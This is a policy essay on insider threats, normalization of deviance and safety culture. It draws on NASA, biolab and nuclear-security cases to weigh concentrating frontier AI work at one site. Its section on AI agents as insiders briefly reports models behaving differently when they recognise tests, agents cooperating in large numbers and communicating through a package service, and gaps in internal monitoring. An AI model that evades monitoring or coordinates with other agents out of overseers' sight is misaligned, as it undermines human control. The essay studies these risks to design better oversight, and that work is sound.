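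Screening for dangerous insiders is difficult partly because they are rare. Suppose one of the roughly 8,900 people in the United States with approved access to select agents would misuse it, and a screening test catches 90% of such people but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The test would flag about 445 harmless people and probably the dangerous one. Laboratories could not fire them all, and if they learned to treat most warnings as false, they might ignore the correct one too.

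Screening for mental illness also discourages honesty. Someone who expects to lose their career for admitting to treatment may hide it, as Ivins did, or avoid treatment. A two-person rule doesn't depend on predicting anyone's behaviour, and it would have made it harder for Ivins to work alone at night with the spores. But it needs more staff, and in a BSL-4 laboratory it puts a second person in the room with the virus.

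### When more guards make a site less secure

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire in three ways. Each new guard might be a traitor who defeats all the others, which is a common-cause failure. Guards may also try less hard when they expect someone else to respond, which Sagan calls social shirking. And managers who feel better protected may take more risks.

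*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan) illustrates the first point with aircraft engines. A second engine keeps a plane flying if the other one stops. But any engine can catch fire and destroy the plane, so each added engine makes a fatal fire more likely.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a numerical example that Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, later varied. In Sagan's example, one guard alone has a 75% chance of stopping an attack. Each extra guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points, so two guards have a 60% chance each. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. With three guards it falls to 83%, and with six it is zero.

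Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on the assumption. If each extra guard instead multiplies every guard's chance of stopping an attack by 0.85, their combined chance peaks at five guards and then declines slowly. If the multiplier is 0.95, more guards are almost always better. The table gives the combined chance in each version. The last row is a new example in which no guard shirks, but each has a 1% chance of being a traitor who lets the attackers in.

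| Assumption | 1 guard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | 75% | 84% | 83% | 76% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Each extra guard multiplies by 0.85 | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 92% | 91% | 85% |
| Each extra guard multiplies by 0.95 | 75% | 92% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99% | Over 99% |
| No shirking, 1% chance of a traitor | 74% | 92% | 96% | 96% | 95% | 94% | 90% |

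Bunn thought the first row implausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think the guards are useless. He also saw ways that having more guards helps. Guards who expect to be outgunned may run away, while a larger force is more likely to stand and fight. One traitor could be decisive among five guards facing three attackers, but probably not among twenty. A two-person rule also requires enough people to staff it.

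Nobody had published data on how strong any of these effects are. In Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation, traitors could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse. But the simulation starts from Sagan's assumptions, so it shows only that the argument is consistent. Bunn suggested measuring the effects in mock attacks. A government planning an AI site could run mock attacks with its security staff before deciding how many to hire.

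At an AI site, the administrators who run the monitoring and control the passwords are the people most like Sagan's guards, and they have access to more than almost anyone else. Hiring more of them helps only if each has limited access and someone outside the team can see what they do.

### What past insiders had in common

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) collected cases from armies, banks, intelligence agencies and nuclear plants. They note that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In one database of thefts from guarded non-nuclear sites, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts.

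Bunn and Sagan warn that organisations proud of their carefully chosen staff are slow to suspect them. In 1984, after India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, ordered an attack on Sikh separatists, security officials strengthened the protection around her home against outsiders. Other officials suggested moving her Sikh guards to the outer perimeter. She refused because it would have damaged her politically, and two of those guards killed her. Yet removing guards because of their religion would have been unjust to nearly all of them. Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, was harmed by the opposite error, too much suspicion. Prosecutors accused him of stealing weapon designs for China but never proved it, and the judge apologised.

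Warning signs are common, but organisations often ignore them. In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97% had already worried supervisors or colleagues, and 92% acted after a setback at work such as a dismissal or a dispute. The study covered only saboteurs, so these figures don't show how likely someone with the same warning signs is to commit sabotage, and many such people never do. Still, Bunn and Sagan point out that a fair complaints process and better treatment of staff cost little, and they are worth having even if they prevent no attacks.

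Managers may also transfer a difficult employee instead of dealing with the problem. Before the army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, he had defended suicide bombers in front of his superiors for years. They gave him good reviews, and he was about to move to another base, where he would be someone else's responsibility. If all frontier AI work happened at one site, managers couldn't transfer a difficult employee to another. But barring someone from the site would end that person's career in the field, at least in that country, which might make colleagues more reluctant to report anything.

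Two-person rules can fail as well. About a tenth of the crimes in one database involved insiders working together. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from a bank in Northern Ireland by holding hostage the families of the two managers needed to open the vault. Background checks don't protect against this kind of coercion, and with a single national site, it would be obvious to a foreign state whom to threaten.

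Insiders also know how the security works. At one Russian nuclear institute, staff switched off a sensitive radiation detector every Thursday because emissions from a neighbouring building triggered it that day, so a thief on the staff would have known when to steal. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database to see whether anyone was investigating him.

### Staff with access to AI secrets

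AI companies have already lost secrets to their own employees. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said that over roughly a year from May 2022, Ding copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the chips and software Google uses to train AI, while he was building business interests in China. Google did not discover most of this until the end of 2023. A colleague once scanned Ding's badge at the office door, which made it look as if Ding was at work when he was in China. In August 2025 the AI company xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking secrets to OpenAI.

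Strict limits on data leaving the network might have stopped Ding, but a guard at a data centre would not have, because he needed only the documents. Ding could take only Google's information, whereas an engineer with similar access to a single joint project might reach the methods of every company in it, unless its managers kept the teams' files apart.

Government security clearances would add checks that companies can't easily make, such as searches of intelligence records. They would also shrink the pool of recruits, because US clearances normally go only to citizens. The think tank MacroPolo found that only about 37% of leading AI researchers working in the United States in 2022 had earned their first degree there. Many of the others have since become citizens or could do so, but a strict rule would exclude a large share of the field, at least at first, and some of those people would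 go on building AI elsewhere. Clearances also don't catch every spy. British officials cleared Klaus Fuchs before he joined the Manhattan Project, and he passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

People may also be slower to object when the government can end their job by withdrawing their clearance. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears appeals from dismissed federal employees could not review the merits of a clearance decision. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, lost his clearance in 1954 after opposing a rapid programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and the government did not annul the decision until 2022. The protected channels for dissent that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends would therefore need an independent body to review clearance decisions about anyone who used them.

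### AI agents as insiders

AI companies now give their own models much of the access they give staff. Agents write code, run experiments and use internal tools, often with little supervision of each step. An air gap would not change this, because the agents would work inside it. Whoever sets policy for a secure site has to decide whether its personnel rules cover agents and who is responsible for what the agents do.

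Some of the checks work better on AI agents than on people. A developer can test a model thousands of times before trusting it, record everything it does, and withdraw its access in seconds without a dismissal hearing. Nobody can coerce it by threatening its family. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so good results are only limited evidence that it is reliable.

Other checks work poorly on AI agents. The calculation at the start of this section counts 1,200 employees as 1,200 separate risks. A thousand copies of one model are closer to a single risk, because a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them. The July 2026 incidents also showed that agents can cooperate in large numbers. A second copy of the same model is therefore a poor choice for the second person in a two-person rule. A human would be more independent, but can't read everything that thousands of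 agents produce.

Using another developer's model to check agents is a possible compromise, although the models may share some flaws because companies train them in similar ways. Separate companies on one campus could check one another's agents this way if they were willing to share enough. A single project might have only one family of models, and would then need to keep a second, independently trained family to do the checking.

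The rules that Bunn and Sagan's cases suggest for people would be a reasonable start for AI agents. Each agent would have access only to what its current task requires, and a named employee would be responsible for the agent. A separate team would keep logs of what agents do, stored on systems the agents cannot change. Agents would need a person's approval for a few actions, such as copying weights or altering the monitoring. Companies can adopt these rules at their existing sites, but the rules would matter more at a single site, where one agent could have access to much more of the country's AI work.

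## How rule-breaking becomes routine

People who work with a hazard every day can come to accept conditions that would have alarmed them when they started. This happened at NASA and at specialist pathogen laboratories, and some of the same steps occurred in the AI incidents of 2026. Nobody has shown that guarded sites are more prone to this than ordinary ones, but a bad habit at a site that many others depend on can put all of them at risk.

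### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The evening before the launch, engineers had warned that cold weather might stop the rings from sealing. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the launch was a terrible mistake but not misconduct, disagreeing with the many people who had concluded that NASA's managers gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

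The mistake took years to develop. The joint's designers had assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings at all, but engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. From then on, NASA repeated the same cycle:

1. Engineers find a sign of danger, such as a scorched ring.
2. They formally record it as a possible threat.
3. They study it and find reasons to think the shuttle can tolerate it.
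4. Managers officially accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies and comes back safely.

The next time engineers found damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, not with the original design. Each step was small, so nobody noticed how far the limit had moved. The engineers also made repeated fixes, including a heat-resistant putty. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

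Vaughan's later essay *System Effects* describes three ways the warnings misled people. Some were mixed because a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Others were weak because the circumstances were so unusual that engineers did not expect them to recur. The rest were so frequent that they began to look like normal operation.

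A run of safe flights is poor evidence that a risk is small. The shuttle had flown 24 times before the Challenger accident. If every launch had carried a 4% chance of disaster, which no one would knowingly have accepted, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 38%.

Vaughan also explains why nobody stepped in. NASA's funding from Congress depended on its launch schedule, so the agency stopped flights for obvious dangers but not to study an ambiguous one at length. Senior officials knew about the damaged rings, but their formal reviews, though open and adversarial, relied on analysis from the same project teams that had already judged the rings safe. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", meaning that an organisation's structure hides how serious a problem is, even when nobody is concealing anything.

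### How this differs from negligence and gambling

In the process Vaughan describes, people look carefully, write down what they see and sincerely conclude that it is safe. This differs from negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care, as when a technician doesn't bother to look at the rings. It also differs from deliberate risk-taking, which means knowingly accepting a danger for some benefit. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her finding that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'". The people involved may not even break a written rule, because the procedures allow them to approve each exception.

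The presidential commission that investigated the accident took a harsher view. It thought NASA had taken growing risks apparently "because they got away with it the last time". The two accounts agree on most of the events but lead to different remedies. Punishment may deter people who knowingly take risks, but it has little effect on those who believe they are already being careful. An assessor can detect negligence from gaps in a team's records, but a team that has drifted may have complete records in which every decision looks reasonable. The assessor can see the drift only by comparing the latest decision with the first one.

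After Challenger, NASA transferred the managers involved or let them retire early, and it changed its review procedures. It also centralised control by moving management of the shuttle programme from Houston to its headquarters. In February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had been falling off for years. A few days after the accident, the programme's manager said of the foam, "We were comfortable with it," and doubted that it was the cause.

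The board that investigated Columbia found that the organisational causes closely matched those of Challenger. Vaughan worked on the board's staff, so its agreement with her theory is not independent support for it. The case is still a warning against expecting central control to solve the problem, but it isn't a full test because NASA never gave its new headquarters safety office the direct authority the commission had asked for. Each centre kept its own safety staff, funded by the activities they checked.

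NASA was under pressure to launch shuttles even though it had no domestic rival, so a single AI project could come under similar pressure from a budget or a political deadline.

### The SARS infection in Taiwan

In December 2003 a researcher caught SARS in a BSL-4 laboratory at a military institute near Taipei. Much of the detail comes from *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, a review by DRASTIC, a group that investigates the origins of the COVID-19 virus. The researcher, a lieutenant colonel, found that a bag of waste had leaked inside a sealed transport cabinet. The recommended cleaning method, hydrogen peroxide vapour, takes several hours. He was flying to a conference in Singapore the next day, so he decided to spray the spill with ethanol and leave it for ten minutes. When he couldn't reach it with the cabinet's built-in gloves, he opened the cabinet and put his head inside, wearing an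 ordinary mask and surgical gloves.

This took minutes, and nobody has shown that he had done it before. It could have been one hurried person's bad decision, but some of the conditions around it had become routine. He regularly worked shifts of 12 to 14 hours, usually alone. "You can't blame him. His workload was very heavy," an investigator told AP. The laboratory had no record of his being there that day because he had lost his access card and borrowed someone else's.

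The laboratory didn't detect the accident. The researcher developed a fever after returning from Singapore and told the university's clinic that he had flu, but nobody followed up during his six days of absence. He suspected SARS but stayed at home because he was afraid of disgracing the laboratory, until his father persuaded him to go to hospital. About 95 of his contacts went into quarantine, and none had caught the virus. Taipei Times (2003) reported that Taiwan's health officials temporarily stopped all research on SARS cultures, so one researcher's shortcut also halted other laboratories' work.

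Taiwan had a warning three months before the accident, when a student in Singapore caught SARS in a BSL-3 laboratory after 20 minutes of training. It responded by drafting safety rules for its own BSL-3 laboratories and published the draft in December. The accident happened that month in a BSL-4 laboratory, one level above those the draft covered.

### Live anthrax from the CDC and Dugway

In June 2014, scientists at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta were using anthrax to test a quicker way to identify dangerous bacteria. They were supposed to kill the anthrax and confirm it was dead before it left their BSL-3 laboratory. Instead of an approved method, they used a chemical treatment that did not reliably kill anthrax spores. They saw nothing growing on their culture plates after 24 hours and sent the samples to laboratories with less strict precautions. A week later, a scientist noticed bacteria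 on one of the plates, which the laboratory had not yet destroyed. About 80 staff may have been exposed, but none fell ill.

The 2014 anthrax exposure at the CDC is a weaker example of normalization than Challenger. The scientists had no written plan approved by senior staff, so they had no clear standard to drift away from. The warning signs were for the agency as a whole. In 2006 the same laboratory had sent other laboratories anthrax that was supposed to be dead but wasn't. According to Taipei Times (2014), the CDC's director called the 2014 exposure a "wake-up call", and a congressional committee chairman called that description a "dangerous understatement".

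The Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah was the laboratory mentioned earlier that sent live anthrax to almost 200 others over 12 years. It was supposed to send them dead anthrax for research and for testing detection equipment. Staff were supposed to kill each batch with radiation, then test it by trying to grow bacteria from a small sample. But nobody had established that the radiation dose was always high enough, and the test could miss a few surviving spores. The procedure looked reliable because, in all that time, the laboratories receiving the shipments noticed nothing wrong.

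In May 2015 a company in Maryland grew live anthrax from one of Dugway's samples. The Pentagon then tested Dugway's remaining batches, and 17 of 33 contained live spores. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. Investigators found that the Pentagon's laboratories had no common standard for the radiation dose used to kill the spores or the test used to check that they were dead, so Dugway's staff could follow their local procedure and still send out live bacteria.

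Of the three cases, Dugway is the most relevant to concentration. Because one site supplied so many laboratories, its faulty procedure affected all of them. If each laboratory had killed its own anthrax, there would have been many more procedures to get wrong, but a mistake in one would have stayed in that laboratory. A single AI site that prepared test environments or security software for a whole country would have the same problem, though correcting a procedure there would also correct it everywhere.

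### Whether elite sites are more prone to it

There are good reasons to expect drift at an elite, heavily guarded site. Few outsiders see the work, so there are few newcomers to question habits. Staff may work alone because few people have permission to enter. If the work is important to the state, managers have a strong reason to tolerate a warning. A country with only one site also cannot compare it with a similar one, and such a comparison might have exposed Dugway's weak test years earlier.

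But elite sites usually have better training, more alarms and more frequent inspections than ordinary laboratories. Their staff know that the material they handle could kill them. They can also afford repairs and extra people, although the deferred work on Pirbright's drain shows that important tenants don't guarantee maintenance.

The cases can't settle the question because investigators mostly study failures. After an accident, they search years of records for warnings that people ignored, and they usually find some. Suppose they found ignored warnings at nine out of ten laboratories that had accidents. This would be alarming if only one in ten accident-free laboratories had them. If nine in ten did, ignored warnings wouldn't help predict which laboratories would have accidents. Accident investigations provide only the figure for laboratories that had accidents.

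Publicity around famous sites adds another bias. A mistake with live anthrax at the CDC leads to congressional hearings, whereas a similar mistake at a small private laboratory may never become public. The list of known cases would therefore include many elite institutions even if they were safer than the rest.

Routine audits are a better source, because inspectors also visit sites that have not had an accident. Taiwan began auditing its high-containment laboratories every year after the SARS infection. Auditors found that some institutions had no inventory of their dangerous material and others had not completed the yearly safety tests on their equipment. These findings show that lapses also occur at laboratories without a known accident. Researchers would have to follow the audited laboratories for years to learn which lapses lead to accidents.

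### The same steps at AI companies

The UK AI Security Institute's near miss in July 2026 fits Vaughan's account well, because an old decision to allow open internet access had become the baseline for testing stronger models.

The weeks before the Hugging Face attack fit this pattern less well. OpenAI continued or resumed its tests after each of the warnings described earlier, when no serious harm was visible. But the people who handled one warning didn't necessarily know about the others, so the case looks more like structural secrecy than a limit that everyone had gradually relaxed.

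The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI as saying that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That is probably true, but the important alarm is easy to pick out in hindsight. To judge whether the on-call staff were unreasonable to let the test continue in June, an assessor would need to know how many similar alarms they received and how many turned out to be harmless.

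In some cases, a company already had a useful safeguard but wasn't using it internally. According to OpenAI's technical report, the protections on its public products would have classified the attack as unsafe. In *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said in interviews that AI companies had often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. If staff do most of their work with the safeguards off, that can come to seem normal.

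In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, including training runs that nobody was monitoring when the outside testing began. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not checked the fixes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that has several automated layers and passes serious cases to people. The company now monitors every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models.

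Time pressure is harder to assess from outside. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing of new models from months to days. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Both can be true, and faster tests aren't necessarily worse. But after a few rushed releases without a visible disaster, managers may come to treat a few days as normal and have to be persuaded to allow more.

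### When companies revise their own commitments

The leading AI companies have published policies on which precautions they will take when a model reaches a given level of danger. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) points out that each company writes its own policy, judges its own compliance and can change the rules. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax some requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar protections. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its third level of precautions had to stop, about a week before releasing its first model under that level. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic weakened its policy again in February 2026 under competitive pressure.

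Publicly changing a policy differs from drifting away from it. A company may have learned that a rule was useless, or it may have knowingly accepted more risk because its competitors had, as the race model described earlier predicts. But a series of revisions can also turn into drift if managers compare each version only with the previous one. The timing is also a reason for suspicion, because a limit that changes just as a model reaches it did not restrain anyone, even if the new limit is sensible.

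Companies sometimes act on warnings instead of explaining them away. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after seeing failures its tests had missed. It wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. OpenAI published this account on July 20, the day it connected the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. A company can evidently respond well to one warning while missing another, so one good or bad example is weak evidence of its general habits.

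OpenAI has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would make it harder to restart a run without explaining an earlier alarm. But NASA also held formal reviews before every launch, and they approved launches despite the damaged rings because the reviewers depended on the project teams' evidence. Outside reviewers of an AI training run would need to be able to run some tests themselves.

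### Signs an assessor can check

Most of the warning signs leave records, so an assessor can look for them before an accident.

| Sign | What to ask for | What should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers accumulate | Every current exception to a safety rule, with its end date | Managers renew exceptions without new analysis |
| Repairs are overdue | The maintenance list, with dates and the person responsible | The same fault stays on the list year after year |
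| Staff routinely dismiss alarms | The alarm log and the reason for closing each case | The same brief explanation appears again and again |
| Near misses have no follow-up | Near-miss reports and the changes that resulted | Many reports but no changes, or no reports at all |
| Limits keep moving | The first version of each limit and every later one | Small changes add up to a large one |
| Safety tests get shorter | Planned and actual time for each test | Time falls as a deadline approaches |
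| People bypass access rules | Entry records, shift lists and shared accounts | Long shifts alone, or borrowed cards and passwords |
| Warnings stop at junior levels | The path of a few recent warnings through the organisation | Nobody with the power to stop work heard about them |

As with accident rates, an assessor should compare these records with the amount of work done. More near-miss reports can be a good sign, because staff may have become more willing to admit mistakes. Ross and Harper note that senior managers can discourage reporting by creating a culture of fear, so an assessor should also speak to junior staff without their managers in the room.

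Published reports help less, because the organisation chooses what to include. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of worrying model behaviour from the previous six months. Outsiders can learn from those cases but can't tell how many others the company left out or whether the total is rising.

Paper records can look better than the work itself. An assessor can choose 20 closed alarms at random and investigate them again, or watch staff carry out a procedure and compare it with the written version. The assessor can also send a realistic practice warning through the system and time how long it takes to reach someone who can stop the work.

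## How concentration changes the safety culture

Concentrating frontier AI work would change who notices mistakes and who feels free to object to them. One large site could afford better training and maintenance than several small ones, but its staff would have fewer peers to compare themselves with and fewer other places to work. Accident researchers disagree about how far good organisation can make up for such problems. The most useful laboratory case is the Army's institute at Fort Detrick, where regulators halted the most dangerous work in July 2019, 14 months after its wastewater plant failed.

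### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light indicated that it had closed, so the operators misread the situation and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. Perrow argued that accidents like this are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody planned. In a tightly coupled system, each failure sets off the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

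In the 1980s, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents. Their paper *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where they had expected a rigid hierarchy and were surprised by how flexible it was. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck has a duty to stop operations on seeing a danger, without asking permission, and the Navy doesn't punish those who turn out to be wrong. The blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists other habits from later research in this tradition, including independent backups, constant training, learning from near misses and rehearsing failures that have not happened yet.

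The two theories differ most sharply over who should make decisions. Perrow thought that tightly coupled systems need central control because there is no time for discussion. He thought complex systems need local judgement because only people on the spot can see what is going wrong. A system that is both tightly coupled and complex would need central control and local judgement at once, which he considered impossible. The Berkeley researchers replied, in effect, that aircraft carriers manage it by following the hierarchy in routine work and, in an emergency, letting authority move to whoever knows most.

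| Question | High-reliability research | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Do backups help? | Yes, they make up for failures | Often not, because they add complexity and can hide faults |
| Can staff learn from near misses? | Yes, if they report openly | Only partly, because fear of blame distorts the reports |
| What will happen at one large site? | Few accidents, given money, training and open reporting | A serious accident eventually, especially if many systems share a network or power supply |

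Both sides have weak evidence. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether organisations with bad records had the same habits. Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because its supporters can say that any safe system has simply not had its accident yet. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) add that some of the Berkeley examples were never very tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers, for instance, divide the sky into sectors so that trouble in one rarely spreads to the next. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), by Dulac, Marais and Leveson, who also worked on the 2009 paper, concludes that the Berkeley findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

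Frontier AI development looks more like the systems Perrow described than a carrier's flight deck. For example, nobody at OpenAI planned for agents to use its package service as a message board. A central project could make such unplanned uses more of a problem by connecting several companies' systems, or less of one by following the air traffic controllers' example and keeping each group's network separate.

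### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified records on American nuclear weapons to compare normal accident theory with high-reliability theory. This was a hard test for normal accident theory because the military had strong reason to prevent such a terrible accident, and it had the money, discipline and backups that high-reliability researchers recommend.

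No American nuclear weapon had exploded by accident, but Sagan found many close calls. One night in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway.

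Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the record better. He also thought that the strong military culture the Berkeley researchers praised could prevent learning. People who train together, apart from the rest of society, can become so loyal that they dismiss outside experts and hide mistakes from outsiders, sometimes to protect the institution's reputation. Secrecy makes this easier, and commanders then draw lessons from a record that makes events look safer than they were.

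La Porte objected that the Berkeley group had never claimed good organisation could prevent every accident. The close calls also show that some safeguards worked. Sagan had no comparable count of close calls in less secretive organisations, so his study shows how secrecy can block learning but not how much difference it makes. A classified AI project would have many of the features that worried him, including handpicked staff, a foreign rival and legal limits on talking to outsiders.

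### How the Fort Detrick laboratory came to close

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, where Bruce Ivins had worked, is the Defense Department's only laboratory equipped for BSL-4 research, according to the U.S. Army (2020). In 2018 its wastewater went to a plant dating from 1953, which heated the water to kill any pathogens. The plant's replacement, which cost over $30 million, had failed beyond repair in 2016. The old plant's tanks leaked at the top, so workers tried to keep them only half full.

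Young's *Did a Military Lab Spill Anthrax Into Public Waterways?* describes what happened next. In May 2018, floodwater entered the plant's basement. Pumps meant to keep the basement dry forced the water into the tanks, pushing untreated laboratory waste out through the cracks. To make room before more rain came, workers moved waste to outdoor tanks, where someone had disabled the automatic shut-off. On May 25, one of those tanks sprayed an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 gallons onto grass near an open storm drain.

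Perrow's theory fits these spills well, because two precautions, the pumps and the outdoor tanks, helped cause them. But the high-reliability researchers could answer that a careful organisation would have replaced leaking tanks years earlier.

An employee of the National Cancer Institute, which has a building nearby, saw the spray and reported it that morning. Workers checked twice, hours later, but saw nothing and took no further action. The base's commanders learned of the leak only when the employee complained again the following Wednesday, with photographs. The Army's tests found no pathogens, but they consisted of five swabs taken about a week after the spill, after rain had fallen.

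The other main barrier was that staff were supposed to disinfect liquid waste before pouring it down the drain. Between 2015 and early 2022, the institute checked this only once, after the leak, when the laboratories were empty.

The institute then switched to treating its wastewater with chemicals, and CDC inspectors returned several times. Their findings, which the CDC later released with many details removed, include these:

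- In March 2019, inspectors saw a worker repeatedly lean into a room of infected monkeys without a respirator, and recorded this as an exposure to a select agent.
- Two sets of emergency instructions disagreed about whom to call. In an emergency in February 2018, this had delayed an ambulance at the gate.
- In June 2019, inspectors found that staff had propped open a door while moving waste from a room for infected animals.
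- The institute had changed its rules on protective clothing several times in a year, and staff were making more mistakes when taking it off.

The CDC concluded that the institute had "systematically failed" to implement adequate safety procedures. On July 1 and July 11, the institute reported two more containment breaches. The CDC suspended its registration on July 18, and Army Times' *The CDC shut down an Army lab* (2019) reported the closure three weeks later. The Army says that no infectious agent was detected outside the containment areas and that employees were never at risk. The claim about employees is hard to reconcile with the exposure inspectors recorded in March.

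### What the shutdown cost

All work with select agents stopped for about four months. From November 2019, the Army and the CDC approved each set of studies separately. The CDC fully restored the registration on March 27, 2020, more than eight months after suspending it. Research on the new coronavirus continued throughout because that virus was not a select agent.

The halted research made up about a third of the institute's budget, according to an opinion article by the journalist Judith Miller and David Franz, a former commander of the institute. The institute dismissed more than 30 experienced contractors, and some senior scientists left. The Pentagon also froze $104 million meant for the institute and another Army laboratory. Roll Call's *Army lab fights coronavirus and its own demons* (2020) reports that the Pentagon was worried about financial mismanagement as well as safety, so the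 closure explains only part of the freeze.

The effect on particular studies is less clear. Mongilio, in *Effect of USAMRIID Shutdown on Research at Fort Detrick Unclear*, describes a $22 million project, led by a New York medical school, to develop antibody treatments for four viruses. Mongilio identifies only one of the four, Crimean-Congo fever virus, as a select agent, so the suspension may have threatened only part of the project.

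The Defense Department had no second BSL-4 laboratory to take over the work. Civilian ones existed, including the National Institutes of Health's facility on the same base, but public accounts don't show whether any took on the halted studies. Moving an animal experiment would have meant finding space and trained staff and getting new approvals, and this could easily have taken as long as the closure.

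### Whether a site can be too important to close

The Fort Detrick case shows that regulators can close an important laboratory, but it also suggests that a laboratory's importance makes them slower to act. CDC inspectors had visited the old plant every year without noticing its condition, and they let some research resume within days of the flood. The director of the CDC's select-agent programme had spent eight years at the institute, responsible for its compliance with the rules. He told Young that he had not known about the leaks. Nothing shows that he favoured his old employer, but in a field this small, inspectors and the people they inspect are often former colleagues.

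Pressure to reopen the institute grew with the pandemic. Members of Congress from Maryland urged the Pentagon to settle its concerns without further interrupting the work, and a former Pentagon official called for the release of the money. The CDC lifted its last restrictions about two weeks after the United States declared a national emergency. The public record doesn't show whether the emergency affected the decision, and the institute may have finished its repairs by then.

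Local politicians also defend their laboratories. When the government halted work at the National Institutes of Health's laboratory on the base in 2025, the mayor and council of Frederick were "deeply troubled" and called the laboratory a vital asset, according to Legal Insurrection's *HHS Officially Suspends Research at NIH High-Security Pathogen Lab*.

Closing a country's only frontier AI site would be harder than closing the Army's institute. The CDC belonged to a different department from the institute, the country had other BSL-4 laboratories, and no rival was about to overtake the Army in the study of Ebola. Open AI models are only months behind, so the country could lose its lead during an eight-month closure.

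Designers could make closure less disruptive by dividing the site into parts that a regulator can shut separately. The CDC began with a partial closure on July 12, 2019, when it ordered work to stop only in the areas connected with the two breaches. A second site able to take over essential work would help more, although the country would then have two sites to guard.

### What a large site could do better

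The usual argument for a large site is that it can hire specialists. Fort Detrick once attracted young scientists who went on to senior posts elsewhere, but Miller and Franz say that by 2020 about 300 of its 800 staff were contractors on unstable funding. The site had also gone through five commanders in ten years, few of them research scientists. A government AI project would compete with companies for staff and might change leaders after every election, so it would need long contracts and stable budgets to keep its expertise.

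A large budget also doesn't guarantee maintenance. Fort Detrick's new $1.1 billion laboratory was due to open in 2017 but still hadn't opened in 2020, while the old plant decayed. People often delay repairs to a building they expect to abandon soon, as Bedson did in Birmingham. Similarly, the CDC noticed that the institute had an electronic security system its supplier no longer supported, but didn't plan to replace it before moving to the new building. An AI project waiting for its next data centre could put off security updates for the same reason.

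Common procedures are easier to introduce under one management, but the institute had inconsistent rules even within its own buildings. A 2016 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general found untested procedures, irregular inspections and faults that managers had not corrected across the military's laboratories, even though they had a common owner.

The case for pooling experience is stronger, since every team can learn from one team's mistake. But pooling experience doesn't require a single site. After Three Mile Island, American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and shares reports of near misses with them. AI companies could do the same at their present sites. Anthropic's search of its records after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 shows how much one company can learn from another's accident.

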